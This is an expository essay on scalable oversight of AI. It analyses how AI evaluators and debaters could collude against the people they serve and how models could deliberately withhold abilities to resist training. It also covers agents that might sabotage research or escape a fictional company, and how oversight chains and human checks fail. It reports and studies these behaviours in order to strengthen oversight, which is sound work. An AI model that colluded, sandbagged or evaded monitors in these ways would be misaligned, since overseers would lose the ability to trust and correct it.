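Whether a critic protects a judge also depends on the judge's flaws. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment on simulated judges with specific built-in flaws, using a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model received six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words it had guessed by then.

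The judge had to estimate this score from the clue. A negligent judge ignored two of the four bad words. A biased judge considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. Both judges tended to overrate bad clues. In one form of assistance, the solver named the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the judge only had to decide whether the program would guess them all. In another, a critic also named bad words that it expected the program to guess too early.

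The researchers then gave the solver an incentive to deceive by rewarding it for clues that the flawed judge rated more highly than a flawless one would. If an evaluation method still produces good clues under this pressure, its success is less likely to be luck.

| Assistance | Judge's flaw | True score, ordinary reward | True score, incentive to deceive | Judge's accuracy with that incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
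| None | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 25% |
| None | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 22% |
| Solver names its targets | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 67% |
| Solver names its targets | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 65% |
| Critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% |
| Critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 65% |

An unassisted flawless judge produced a true score of 3.29. When there was an incentive to deceive, the unassisted negligent judge estimated the average score at 4.00 when it was really 1.73. The critic almost eliminated this problem, because the judge no longer had to look for bad words itself. For the biased judge, the critic helped no more than having the solver name its targets.

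Much of this follows from the experiment's design. The critic removes the task that the negligent judge does badly but leaves the biased judge's faulty comparison in place. The experiment also could not produce the kind of critic that overwhelmed the judge in the DeepMind runs. As a commenter pointed out, the strongest possible critique always names the bad word that determines the true score, so a critic can't make a good clue look worse than it is. Only the solver had an incentive to deceive. In ordinary language, a critic can exaggerate, and people are susceptible to rhetoric.

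The distinction between the two flaws is still useful. A reviewer who never reaches the failed test in the safety report needs a critic to point it out. A reviewer who reads about the test but believes faulty equipment usually causes such failures will probably dismiss the critic's objection for the same reason. If most people share that belief, a jury won't help either. The training would then have to reward the model for correcting the bias, which the researchers consider "a tall order".

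## Collusion between evaluators

Collusion is cooperation between evaluators, or between an evaluator and the system it evaluates, against the people they serve. For example, a critic colludes with the system that wrote a safety report if it notices a failed test in the report and keeps quiet so that the report will pass. A critic that overlooked the test would also say nothing, but it would just be a weak critic.

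### Shared errors and common purpose

Evaluators can make the same mistake without colluding, as Kohli's nine models sometimes did. Collusion and shared errors look the same to a reviewer, who sees several evaluators agree on a wrong verdict. Better rewards may prevent collusion, because a colluding evaluator could report the flaw but doesn't. They do little about shared errors, because an evaluator can't report a flaw it is unable to detect. Choosing evaluators with different weaknesses reduces shared errors but may not prevent collusion, because evaluators with different abilities can still share a goal.

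Economists studied collusion in human organisations long before anyone proposed AI evaluators. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misrepresent what a supervisor has found from an agreement that the supervisor won't look. An AI evaluator that skims a safety report on purpose and declares it sound is engaging in the second kind of collusion. This may be harder to prove afterwards, because the evaluator never learned of any flaws it could have concealed.

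### Supervisors who side with the supervised

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a factory with an owner, a supervisor and a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces arrive, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can observe every payment, a supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by lying, so the owner can base the worker's pay on the report.

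Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. Suppose the worker loses $10 for each reported fault, and the supervisor finds three. An honest report costs the worker $30 and earns the supervisor nothing extra. If the worker pays the supervisor $15 to report no faults, each of them is $15 better off. Fining the supervisor instead of the worker doesn't help, because the two still gain jointly by hiding the faults. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the supervisor, whatever the pay, and would do better not to hire one. The owner does better if a later result, such as customer complaints, reveals something about quality, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on it.

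Colluders usually reward each other with something other than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, which made it hard for managers to get information from the foremen. Tirole argues that long relationships help such coalitions to form, which may explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move officials between posts. Moving officials works because the newcomer has no ties to the people under supervision. A developer can imitate this by giving each task to a fresh copy of an AI evaluator, but the fresh copy may have the same goals as the copy it replaces, and so might still collude.

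### Who monitors the monitor

A second supervisor could check the first, but would then need checking too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* According to Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Hurwicz proposed arranging the monitors in a circle. B monitors A, C monitors how well B does this, and A monitors C. Everyone is monitored, but everyone also has some indirect power over their own monitor, which Strulovici thinks makes the circle vulnerable to collusion.

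*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that ties the monitor's pay to the accuracy of the reports. In Rahman's 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same defect, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count. Ann therefore sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

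Rahman's main example has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to shirk. Suppose the owner tells him to shirk on one day in ten, and an inspection takes Robinson effort worth $1. Robinson earns $2 for correctly reporting that Friday worked, $18 for correctly reporting that he shirked, and nothing for a wrong report. The table compares Robinson's average gain, after subtracting the effort of any inspection, with a flat wage of $3.60.

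| What Robinson does | Flat wage | Rahman's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects and reports honestly | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| Rests and always reports work | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Rests after Friday reveals his instructions | $3.60 | $3.60 |

The $18 payment compensates for how rarely Friday shirks, so both guesses are equally good, and an honest inspection leaves Robinson 80 cents better off than either. If Friday shirked on only one day in a hundred, the owner would lose less work but would have to pay $180 for each correct report of shirking. Rahman suggests a harmless test in which Friday changes the colour of his socks instead of shirking, as long as Robinson can discover this only by inspecting.

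This contract also ends the regress. Suppose Robinson finds a quicker way to inspect. If some secret instruction to Friday would make Robinson's reports differ from those of an honest inspector, the owner can give that instruction and adjust the payments to punish the shortcut. If no such instruction exists, the shortcut catches shirking just as well as a full inspection, and the owner can allow it. The same reasoning applies to any shortcut within the shortcut, and the series of shortcuts must end if Robinson has a finite number of options.

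The last row of the table shows that the contract fails if Friday tells Robinson about his instructions. Robinson then saves the dollar an inspection would cost, and could share it with Friday. Rahman concedes this weakness. Different payments can remove Friday's reason to give the information away, but with only two people they can't stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman notes that adding another worker would make a collusion-proof contract possible.

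### Planted flaws

Airport security already works this way. Rahman notes that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens. Similarly, people who pay online workers to check image quality include some images whose quality they already know.

To test an AI evaluator, a developer could change a number in a safety report's table, or delete the sentence that discloses a failed test, and reward the evaluator for reporting the change. If the evaluator finds all of 100 planted flaws, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of flaws of that kind. The developer has to hide the list of changes from both the evaluator and the system that wrote the report, since that system could otherwise tell the evaluator which flaws were planted.

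Under Rahman's contract, Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when Ann has taken nothing, even if a waiter has stolen from the till. This does no harm in the model as long as everyone else follows instructions. But a safety report may contain real flaws that nobody planted, and an evaluator that loses its reward for mentioning them will learn to report only planted ones. To use the contract here, a developer therefore has to make one change to it, so that someone checks each unexpected objection before deciding the reward, as the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 did.

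Planted flaws must also look like real ones. When Friday shirks on instruction, he acts exactly as he would if he shirked by choice, so Robinson can't treat the two cases differently. An altered table may be easier to recognise as a test, and frontier models can sometimes detect that someone is evaluating them. An evaluator that recognised planted flaws could report all of them and still conceal real ones. Developers can't plant a kind of flaw they have never thought of, so a perfect score is little evidence of how the evaluator handles such flaws.

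### Deals between neighbouring monitors

Strulovici examines a long chain of monitors in which any two neighbours can make a deal. Each monitor may investigate whether the previous one made a false accusation, and earns a reward for exposing it. The person accused is penalised. A monitor who discovers a lie will sell silence to the liar unless the reward for speaking is at least as large as the liar's penalty plus the loss the monitor expects from false accusations by the next monitor.

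A large reward also tempts monitors to make accusations without investigating. Only a penalty from the next monitor can deter this, and the reward for exposing a false accusation must exceed any bribe the accuser would pay to avoid that penalty. If an investigation costs a tenth of the largest reward anyone can afford and uncovers wrongdoing half the time, then by Strulovici's formula rewards have to rise by at least 5.3% per level and would exceed the limit after at most 45 levels. Honest monitoring must therefore stop somewhere in the chain. The monitor just before that point has nothing to gain from being honest, since the next one won't check properly, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first.

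The proof assumes an endless chain of monitors who care only about their payoffs. An oversight tree is finite and usually includes a person who wants the right answer, so the theorem does not rule out honest evaluation there. Strulovici takes the result as evidence that institutions need some people who behave ethically without incentives to do so. For an oversight tree, the result means that layers of self-interested AI evaluators can't replace a trustworthy one, and that much depends on how well the person at the end can check the work.

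### Zero-sum rewards

Debate removes the joint gain from hiding a flaw. In Tirole's factory, the worker and the supervisor jointly lose money to the owner when the supervisor reports a fault, so they can split what they save by hiding it. In a zero-sum debate, Bob receives whatever Alice loses when he exposes her mistake. Their total reward is the same whether or not he speaks, so they would have no surplus to share if he stayed silent. Taking turns to win doesn't help them either, because their total reward over a hundred debates is also fixed.

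This argument assumes that the debaters care only about their rewards. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and each debater also values the release of the new model at v. If Bob exposes the flaw in the safety report, he wins and gets 1, but the company doesn't release the model. If he keeps quiet, he gets −1 + v. Silence is better for him if v is greater than 2, and Alice gains from it too. They don't need to communicate or make a deal, since each only has to pursue the goal they share. Raising the stakes of the debate makes Bob lose more by keeping quiet, but the developer doesn't know v and so can't know how high the stakes must be.

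One reader of the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate compared the setup to a prison where two inmates debate and a third judges. All three would rather escape than win, so they have a reason to cooperate against whoever set up the debate.

Debaters are especially likely to share goals when they are copies of one model, like the solver and critic in the DeepMind experiment. Copies probably have whatever goals training gave the model, and each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Using two different models might reduce the risk of collusion, but wouldn't eliminate it if similar training had given them similar goals.

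Training can still teach a model to argue honestly against itself. Each time Bob wins by exposing a flaw, training makes the model more likely to expose flaws when it plays Bob, even if it also plays Alice. A debater that initially preferred to stay silent could lose this preference, because silence earns it less reward. But training can reinforce exposing flaws only if the model sometimes tries it.

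### Moves that a model never tries

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from behaviour it generates itself. Suppose training samples eight replies from Bob in each debate. If each reply has a 10% chance of naming the flaw, at least one of the eight will name it in 57% of debates. Training can then compare that reply with the others and reinforce it. But if the chance is one in a million, probably no reply will name the flaw in 1,000 such debates. If all eight replies earn the same reward, the reward from that debate does not change the model under GRPO, a common training method.

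A model might avoid a move deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the result. Under the formal definition, the model almost never produces the desired behaviour on some of its training tasks, though it is able to. This ability distinguishes exploration hacking from ordinary failure to learn. The model might show it by behaving as desired when a similar question is worded differently, or after a small change to its weights.

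A debater could consistently hide a few counterarguments from people without performing badly overall. It might still raise many good objections and win often. Its rewards would rise during training much as an honest debater's would, so the developer would see nothing unusual in them.

Jang and colleagues tested whether models can resist training by fine-tuning some to underperform deliberately on selected tasks in biosecurity and AI research. Further reinforcement learning did not bring out the hidden abilities, while the models continued to do well on related tasks. But monitors that read the models' reasoning detected the deception, as did monitors that saw only their actions, and adding random noise to the models' weights also exposed it. Training on examples of good work quickly restored the abilities.

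The researchers had trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment shows that models can resist training, but not that any do so without such preparation. In a separate test, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Jang and colleagues concluded that the main limit on these models was a low tendency to act on such reasoning, rather than an inability to reason strategically. None of the experiments involved debaters. The remedy of training on good examples may also be less useful in debate, because developers would need examples of the objections a debater is withholding and may not know what these are.

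### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* contains such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument rests on four claims:

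1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

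Collusion between debaters matters most for the first claim. The developer can observe that further training no longer changes the rewards much, but this would also happen if both debaters avoided exposing certain flaws. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. If Bob knows of a flaw and says nothing, he could earn more by pointing it out, so the exploration guarantee is also evidence against this kind of collusion.

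No one yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call a major gap in the argument. They suggest training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or using repeated attempts by a trusted model to estimate the least that the debater should have found. They also suggest keeping Alice fixed and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back better arguments. But this test works only if Bob looks for her weaknesses, and a colluding copy of Alice might not. UK AISI strongly expects that exploration guarantees will require new techniques for examining the inside of a model.

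This approach spares developers from having to define or detect scheming. They only have to establish whether the debaters could have earned more reward, which is a narrower question. But the answer is useful only if the reward is good, because a debater that explores thoroughly under a bad reward will find better ways to mislead the judge. The case therefore also needs the second claim, which depends on the judges' accuracy and on a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments.

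For the third claim, the company keeps running debates on the system's answers and actions while the system is in use, and regularly retrains it on the results. Some errors will remain, and the fourth claim must allow for the possibility that the system chooses them to do as much harm as possible. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in each run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The system would make about ten errors per run, which is too few. But if it could coordinate its errors across runs, five runs could be enough.

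Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because the same underlying model would make the same plan each time. Physical separation may also fail in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

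Before using a paper from the data centre, the company would hold several more debates about it and reject it if it failed any. These debates use a version of the same model, trained as a checker. If 20% of false papers passed each debate and the debates were independent, only 0.03% would pass all five of a set of five debates. If the checker colluded with the agent, the same false paper could pass every debate.

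### Collusion with the judge

Zero-sum rewards do not restrain the judge, because the judge isn't one of the competitors. In the safety case, a model simulates human judges to decide most debates. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues recognise that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They propose to rule this out by testing whether the judge can deceive and reason about how to achieve hidden goals. They think this is feasible because the judge only has to imitate people and doesn't need to be superhuman.

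One of the researchers told the reader who raised the prison comparison that collusion with the judge was also a worry, and that the safety case did little to address it. In principle, exploration guarantees could cover the judge as well. The researcher also expected the judge to be much less capable than the debaters, and so perhaps unable to manipulate its own training.

A less capable judge would be less likely to collude but probably easier to mislead, and the DeepMind critic won without its judge's cooperation. Testing the judge for deception would not reveal how easily it is misled, so developers also have to measure how often capable debaters can persuade it of something false.

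## How robustness changes with scale

Oversight can grow in three ways. The supervised system can become much more capable than its judge, developers can add more levels of AI evaluators between the two, and people may have to make more judgments as the work under review gets longer. For example, next year's safety report might come from a far stronger system, run to 3,000 pages and pass through four AI evaluators before a person reads any of it.

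A larger capability gap makes each evaluation harder. Adding levels of oversight divides the gap into smaller ones, but each level can also fail. The number of human judgments can stay small, but then each one may decide the outcome.

### Weak judges and harder questions

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps a weaker judge, using nine sets of two-choice questions. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on every set. It clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, the benefit was small or absent.

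Stronger debaters made the judges slightly more accurate, which suggested that a growing gap between debaters and judge need not do harm as long as both debaters improve together. But nobody had trained these models to win debates, and all of them are now long out of date. In newer experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a weaker judge gets hacked sooner during training, although an extra round of debate can offset this.

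Robustness depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the difference between the models. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report simulations in which one model challenges another's answer and then accepts or rejects it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

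Both tests used the same two models, but on the harder questions Haiku was no longer more likely to approve correct answers than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. On the same hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. A judge that works well on current tasks can therefore fail on harder future ones, even if it improves as quickly as the system it supervises.

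### Ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap. They treat it as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, the Houdini. Every model played both roles against the others, and its results gave it a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

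1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points ahead wins 10 games out of 11.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general capability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. They then tested four games that resemble oversight:

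- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers have to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and picks a side.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a working program, and the Guard has to notice it.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

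The last column of the table estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard, if developers could also use models of intermediate strength as overseers.

| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
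| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while a Guard playing at random would almost never win the other games. At a gap of 400 points, the judge is therefore estimated to do hardly better than chance. More encouragingly, better debaters did not fool judges more often, probably because a stronger liar in a debate also faces a stronger opponent.

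The estimates also extrapolate a long way, since the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart and no Guard played a Houdini 400 points above it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and each set of debate questions had only 20 items. Engels and colleagues instructed the Houdinis to deceive but did not train them to. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models did better because they more often wrote working backdoors, which were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. A model that had learned to write subtle backdoors could change this.

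### How many levels to use

Leike and colleagues hoped that each trustworthy agent could help train a trustworthy successor. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate how often it would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target model. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every level.

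Suppose the gap is g points and developers divide it into n equal steps. Suppose also that a Guard has an advantage of a points over a Houdini of the same general capability, because the game is easier for overseers. In the simplest version of the model, the chain succeeds with probability

P = [1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

More levels make g/n smaller, so each step is easier, but the exponent n is the number of steps that must all go right. The table gives the results for a gap of 400 points.

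| Levels | Gap at each level | Each level succeeds, 400-point advantage | Whole chain, 400-point advantage | Whole chain, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% | 0.03% |

When the Guard has a 400-point advantage, two levels of oversight are best. Adding more makes each step only slightly easier, because the Guard still loses one game in eleven to a Houdini of its own strength. Without the advantage, the Guard loses half its games against an equally strong Houdini, so each additional level makes oversight more likely to fail. One level is therefore best, but it still fails 91% of the time.

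Adding levels helps more when the gap is large. With a 400-point advantage, a single level succeeds 50% of the time at a gap of 400 points, 9% at 800 and 1% at 1,200. With the best number of levels, the success rates are 58%, 33% and 19%. The best chain uses steps of 200 points, so it needs two more levels for every additional 400 points. Dividing the gap slows the decline in success but does not stop it. According to this formula, making steps much smaller than about 174 points is never worthwhile, however large the Guard's advantage.

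When failure has to be rare, the Guard's advantage matters far more than the number of levels. Engels and colleagues point out that US regulators want the risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. For a chain to have a failure rate that low at a gap of 400 points, the Guard would need an advantage of 2,000 points with one level and 1,920 with two, a difference of only 80 points. Instead of adding a second level, developers would get more from redesigning the task to favour the overseer, for example by giving it better evidence.

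The formula assumes that a point of general capability adds one point of skill in both roles, and that neither side has reached the level where skill stops improving. None of the four games fits the first assumption, since one side improved faster than the other in each. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guards gained more from capability, so their advantage grows along the chain and the best number of levels rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more, so two levels are best over a limited range of gaps, but at larger gaps the later Guards are at a disadvantage and a single level is best again.

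### Failures that depend on one another

The formula also multiplies the chances of success at each level, as if the levels succeeded or failed independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies could make errors compound or partly cancel. They measured only single steps, so their experiments can't show which is more likely.

Panel members are supposed to correct one another, so shared errors make additional members less useful. In a chain, however, one failure ruins the result, so it helps if failures coincide. Suppose two levels each succeed 76% of the time. The chain succeeds 58% of the time if the levels are independent, but 76% if they always succeed or fail together. Levels might succeed or fail together if some tasks are easy for every overseer and others are hard for all of them.

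Errors can also carry over from one level to the next. In the model, a successful level produces a fully trustworthy overseer, but an evaluator can approve an AI system that has a subtle flaw. As the new overseer, that system may then miss the same flaw in its successor, or may have learned in training which arguments the evaluator accepts. In the example with a 400-point advantage, two levels beat one only if the second succeeds at least 66% of the time after the first has succeeded. If a hidden flaw reduced the second level's success rate from 76% to 60%, the chain would succeed 46% of the time, and a single level would be better.

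The same calculation applies when a company repeats the process for each new generation of models. If every chain had a 1% chance of failing and any failure were permanent, the chance of avoiding failure would drop to half after 69 repetitions. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this half-life, since a company can lengthen it by making each chain safer or by repeating the process less often.

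### Debate Query Complexity

The remaining question is how much work people have to do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on how people could keep up with AI systems that write code and run experiments on a large scale. For debate, the question has at least a theoretical answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict no matter what a dishonest debater does.

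The judge reads few bits because the opponent tells the judge where to look. Suppose the answer depends on a computation with a trillion elementary steps, each combining two bits into one. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob names a faulty one, which takes about 40 bits. The judge reads those bits, the result of that step and its two inputs, or about 43 bits in total. If the computation were a thousand times longer, the judge would read only about ten more bits.

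The number of queries the judge needs also has a lower limit. Each yes-or-no answer can send the judge to one of two places, so 20 answers can lead to at most 2²⁰, or about a million, places. If the verdict could depend on any bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach every bit, which takes at least about 20 queries. Letting the judge choose where to look at random would save at most about three queries.

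In a debate between people and AI systems, Bob would point to a table on page 212, and the reviewer would make a single judgment about it rather than read it one bit at a time. The human work is then almost the same for a report of 300 pages and one of 3,000, although Alice has to write far more for the longer one. Because the reviewer makes only one judgment, nothing in the debate can correct it. If reviewers are wrong about 5% of the questions debaters bring to them, 5% of the verdicts are wrong, whatever the length of the report.

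A procedure that used 1,000 human answers could be designed to tolerate a few mistakes, but a debate that uses only one answer can't tolerate a mistake in it. Replacing the single reviewer with a panel for the final question removes only the errors that the panel's members don't share. Longer reports give debaters more questions to choose from, and therefore more of the reviewer's errors to target.

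### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

The logarithmic result assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and always knows which step is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how many queries a judge needs when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would need only a logarithmic number.

Li and colleagues proved that if Bob can't tell which subclaim is false, being right 95% of the time takes at least 0.9ρᵈ human answers. Here d is the number of levels and ρ is the sensitivity of each conclusion to errors below it. With ρ = 4, the minimum is 58 answers for a tree with three levels and about 940,000 for one with ten. If Bob could identify the false subclaim at every level, one human answer would be enough for either tree.

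Unless someone can find the flaw, each additional level multiplies the human work by ρ, so shallow arguments take much less work to check than deep ones.

*How to Avoid Debate* reaches a similar result for a single AI system with no opponent. Suppose a conclusion would hold even if 1% of the human answers behind it were wrong. To support a false conclusion, the system must misreport more than 1% of the answers, so someone who checks 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the argument rests on 10,000 answers or 10 million. In the strongest version of the protocol, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers that can be wrong without changing the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on every answer being right, there is no general shortcut and someone has to check them all.

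### Human error in every round

Most of this theory treats human answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues study what happens when the person checking makes mistakes. In their protocol, a person checks an AI system's claim over several rounds, rejecting it as soon as a check fails and accepting it after enough checks pass.

Suppose the person performs a check properly with probability at least c, and a properly performed check exposes a false claim with probability at least d. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − cd. Each pass is evidence for the claim, and the protocol multiplies this evidence from round to round. To accept at most 10% of false claims, the developer needs the combined evidence to reach 10 to 1.

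In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, d is 80% and c starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round as the person tires. One passed check gives evidence of about 4.7 to 1, and two give 22 to 1, which is enough. At most 4.5% of false claims would pass both checks. More checks would lower this share, but each gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product of the chances that each round goes right. If the AI system always responds adequately, the person in the example accepts a true claim at least 97% of the time after two checks, 80% after eleven and 78% after twelve. A developer who wants to accept at least 80% of true claims can therefore rely on this guarantee for reviews of two to eleven checks. Even for a careful person, with a constant 99% chance that each round goes right, the guarantee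 falls to 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred.

Occasional mistakes in individual checks can make it impossible to guarantee the result of a long review. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. An organiser picks requirements at random and checks them against the records. If the schedule violates only one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. An organiser who performs 90% of checks properly would have to require 332 passed checks to accept at most 5% of bad schedules. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would then be 0.9³³², which is practically zero. To accept at least 80% of good schedules, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 checks.

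Random checking works poorly here, because the organiser could check all 100 requirements once and find the conflict 90% of the time. It works much better when a false claim has to be wrong in many places, which is also why an argument takes little work to check in Li and colleagues' protocol. The rule that a single failed check ends the review is also severe. Letting the organiser repeat a failed check would prevent many good schedules from being rejected because of careless mistakes, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding of the requirements.

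Smaller checks help if people perform them much more reliably than larger ones. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify the product of two matrices with the same total effort: multiplying the matrices directly, or running five quick randomised tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. Direct multiplication would accept at most 6.2% of wrong products and at least 93.8% of right ones. The five tests would accept at most 3.3% of wrong products and at least 91.1% of right ones. If the targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones, only the five tests meet both. But the figures for human reliability are assumptions, and direct multiplication also meets both targets if it is assumed to be half as mentally demanding as in the original comparison.

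Their guarantees require c to be a lower limit on the person's reliability in every round, whatever has happened before and however the AI system presents its answers. Unlike the calculation for nested oversight, they do not require the rounds to be independent. Such a limit is hard to establish because a system could present accurate answers in a way that makes the person more likely to misread them, and an average error rate from earlier reviews would not account for this. Nobody has yet measured these limits for human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that gives people the same claims and the same amount of time but varies whether they check everything at once, check small pieces of evidence chosen in advance, or request evidence as they go.
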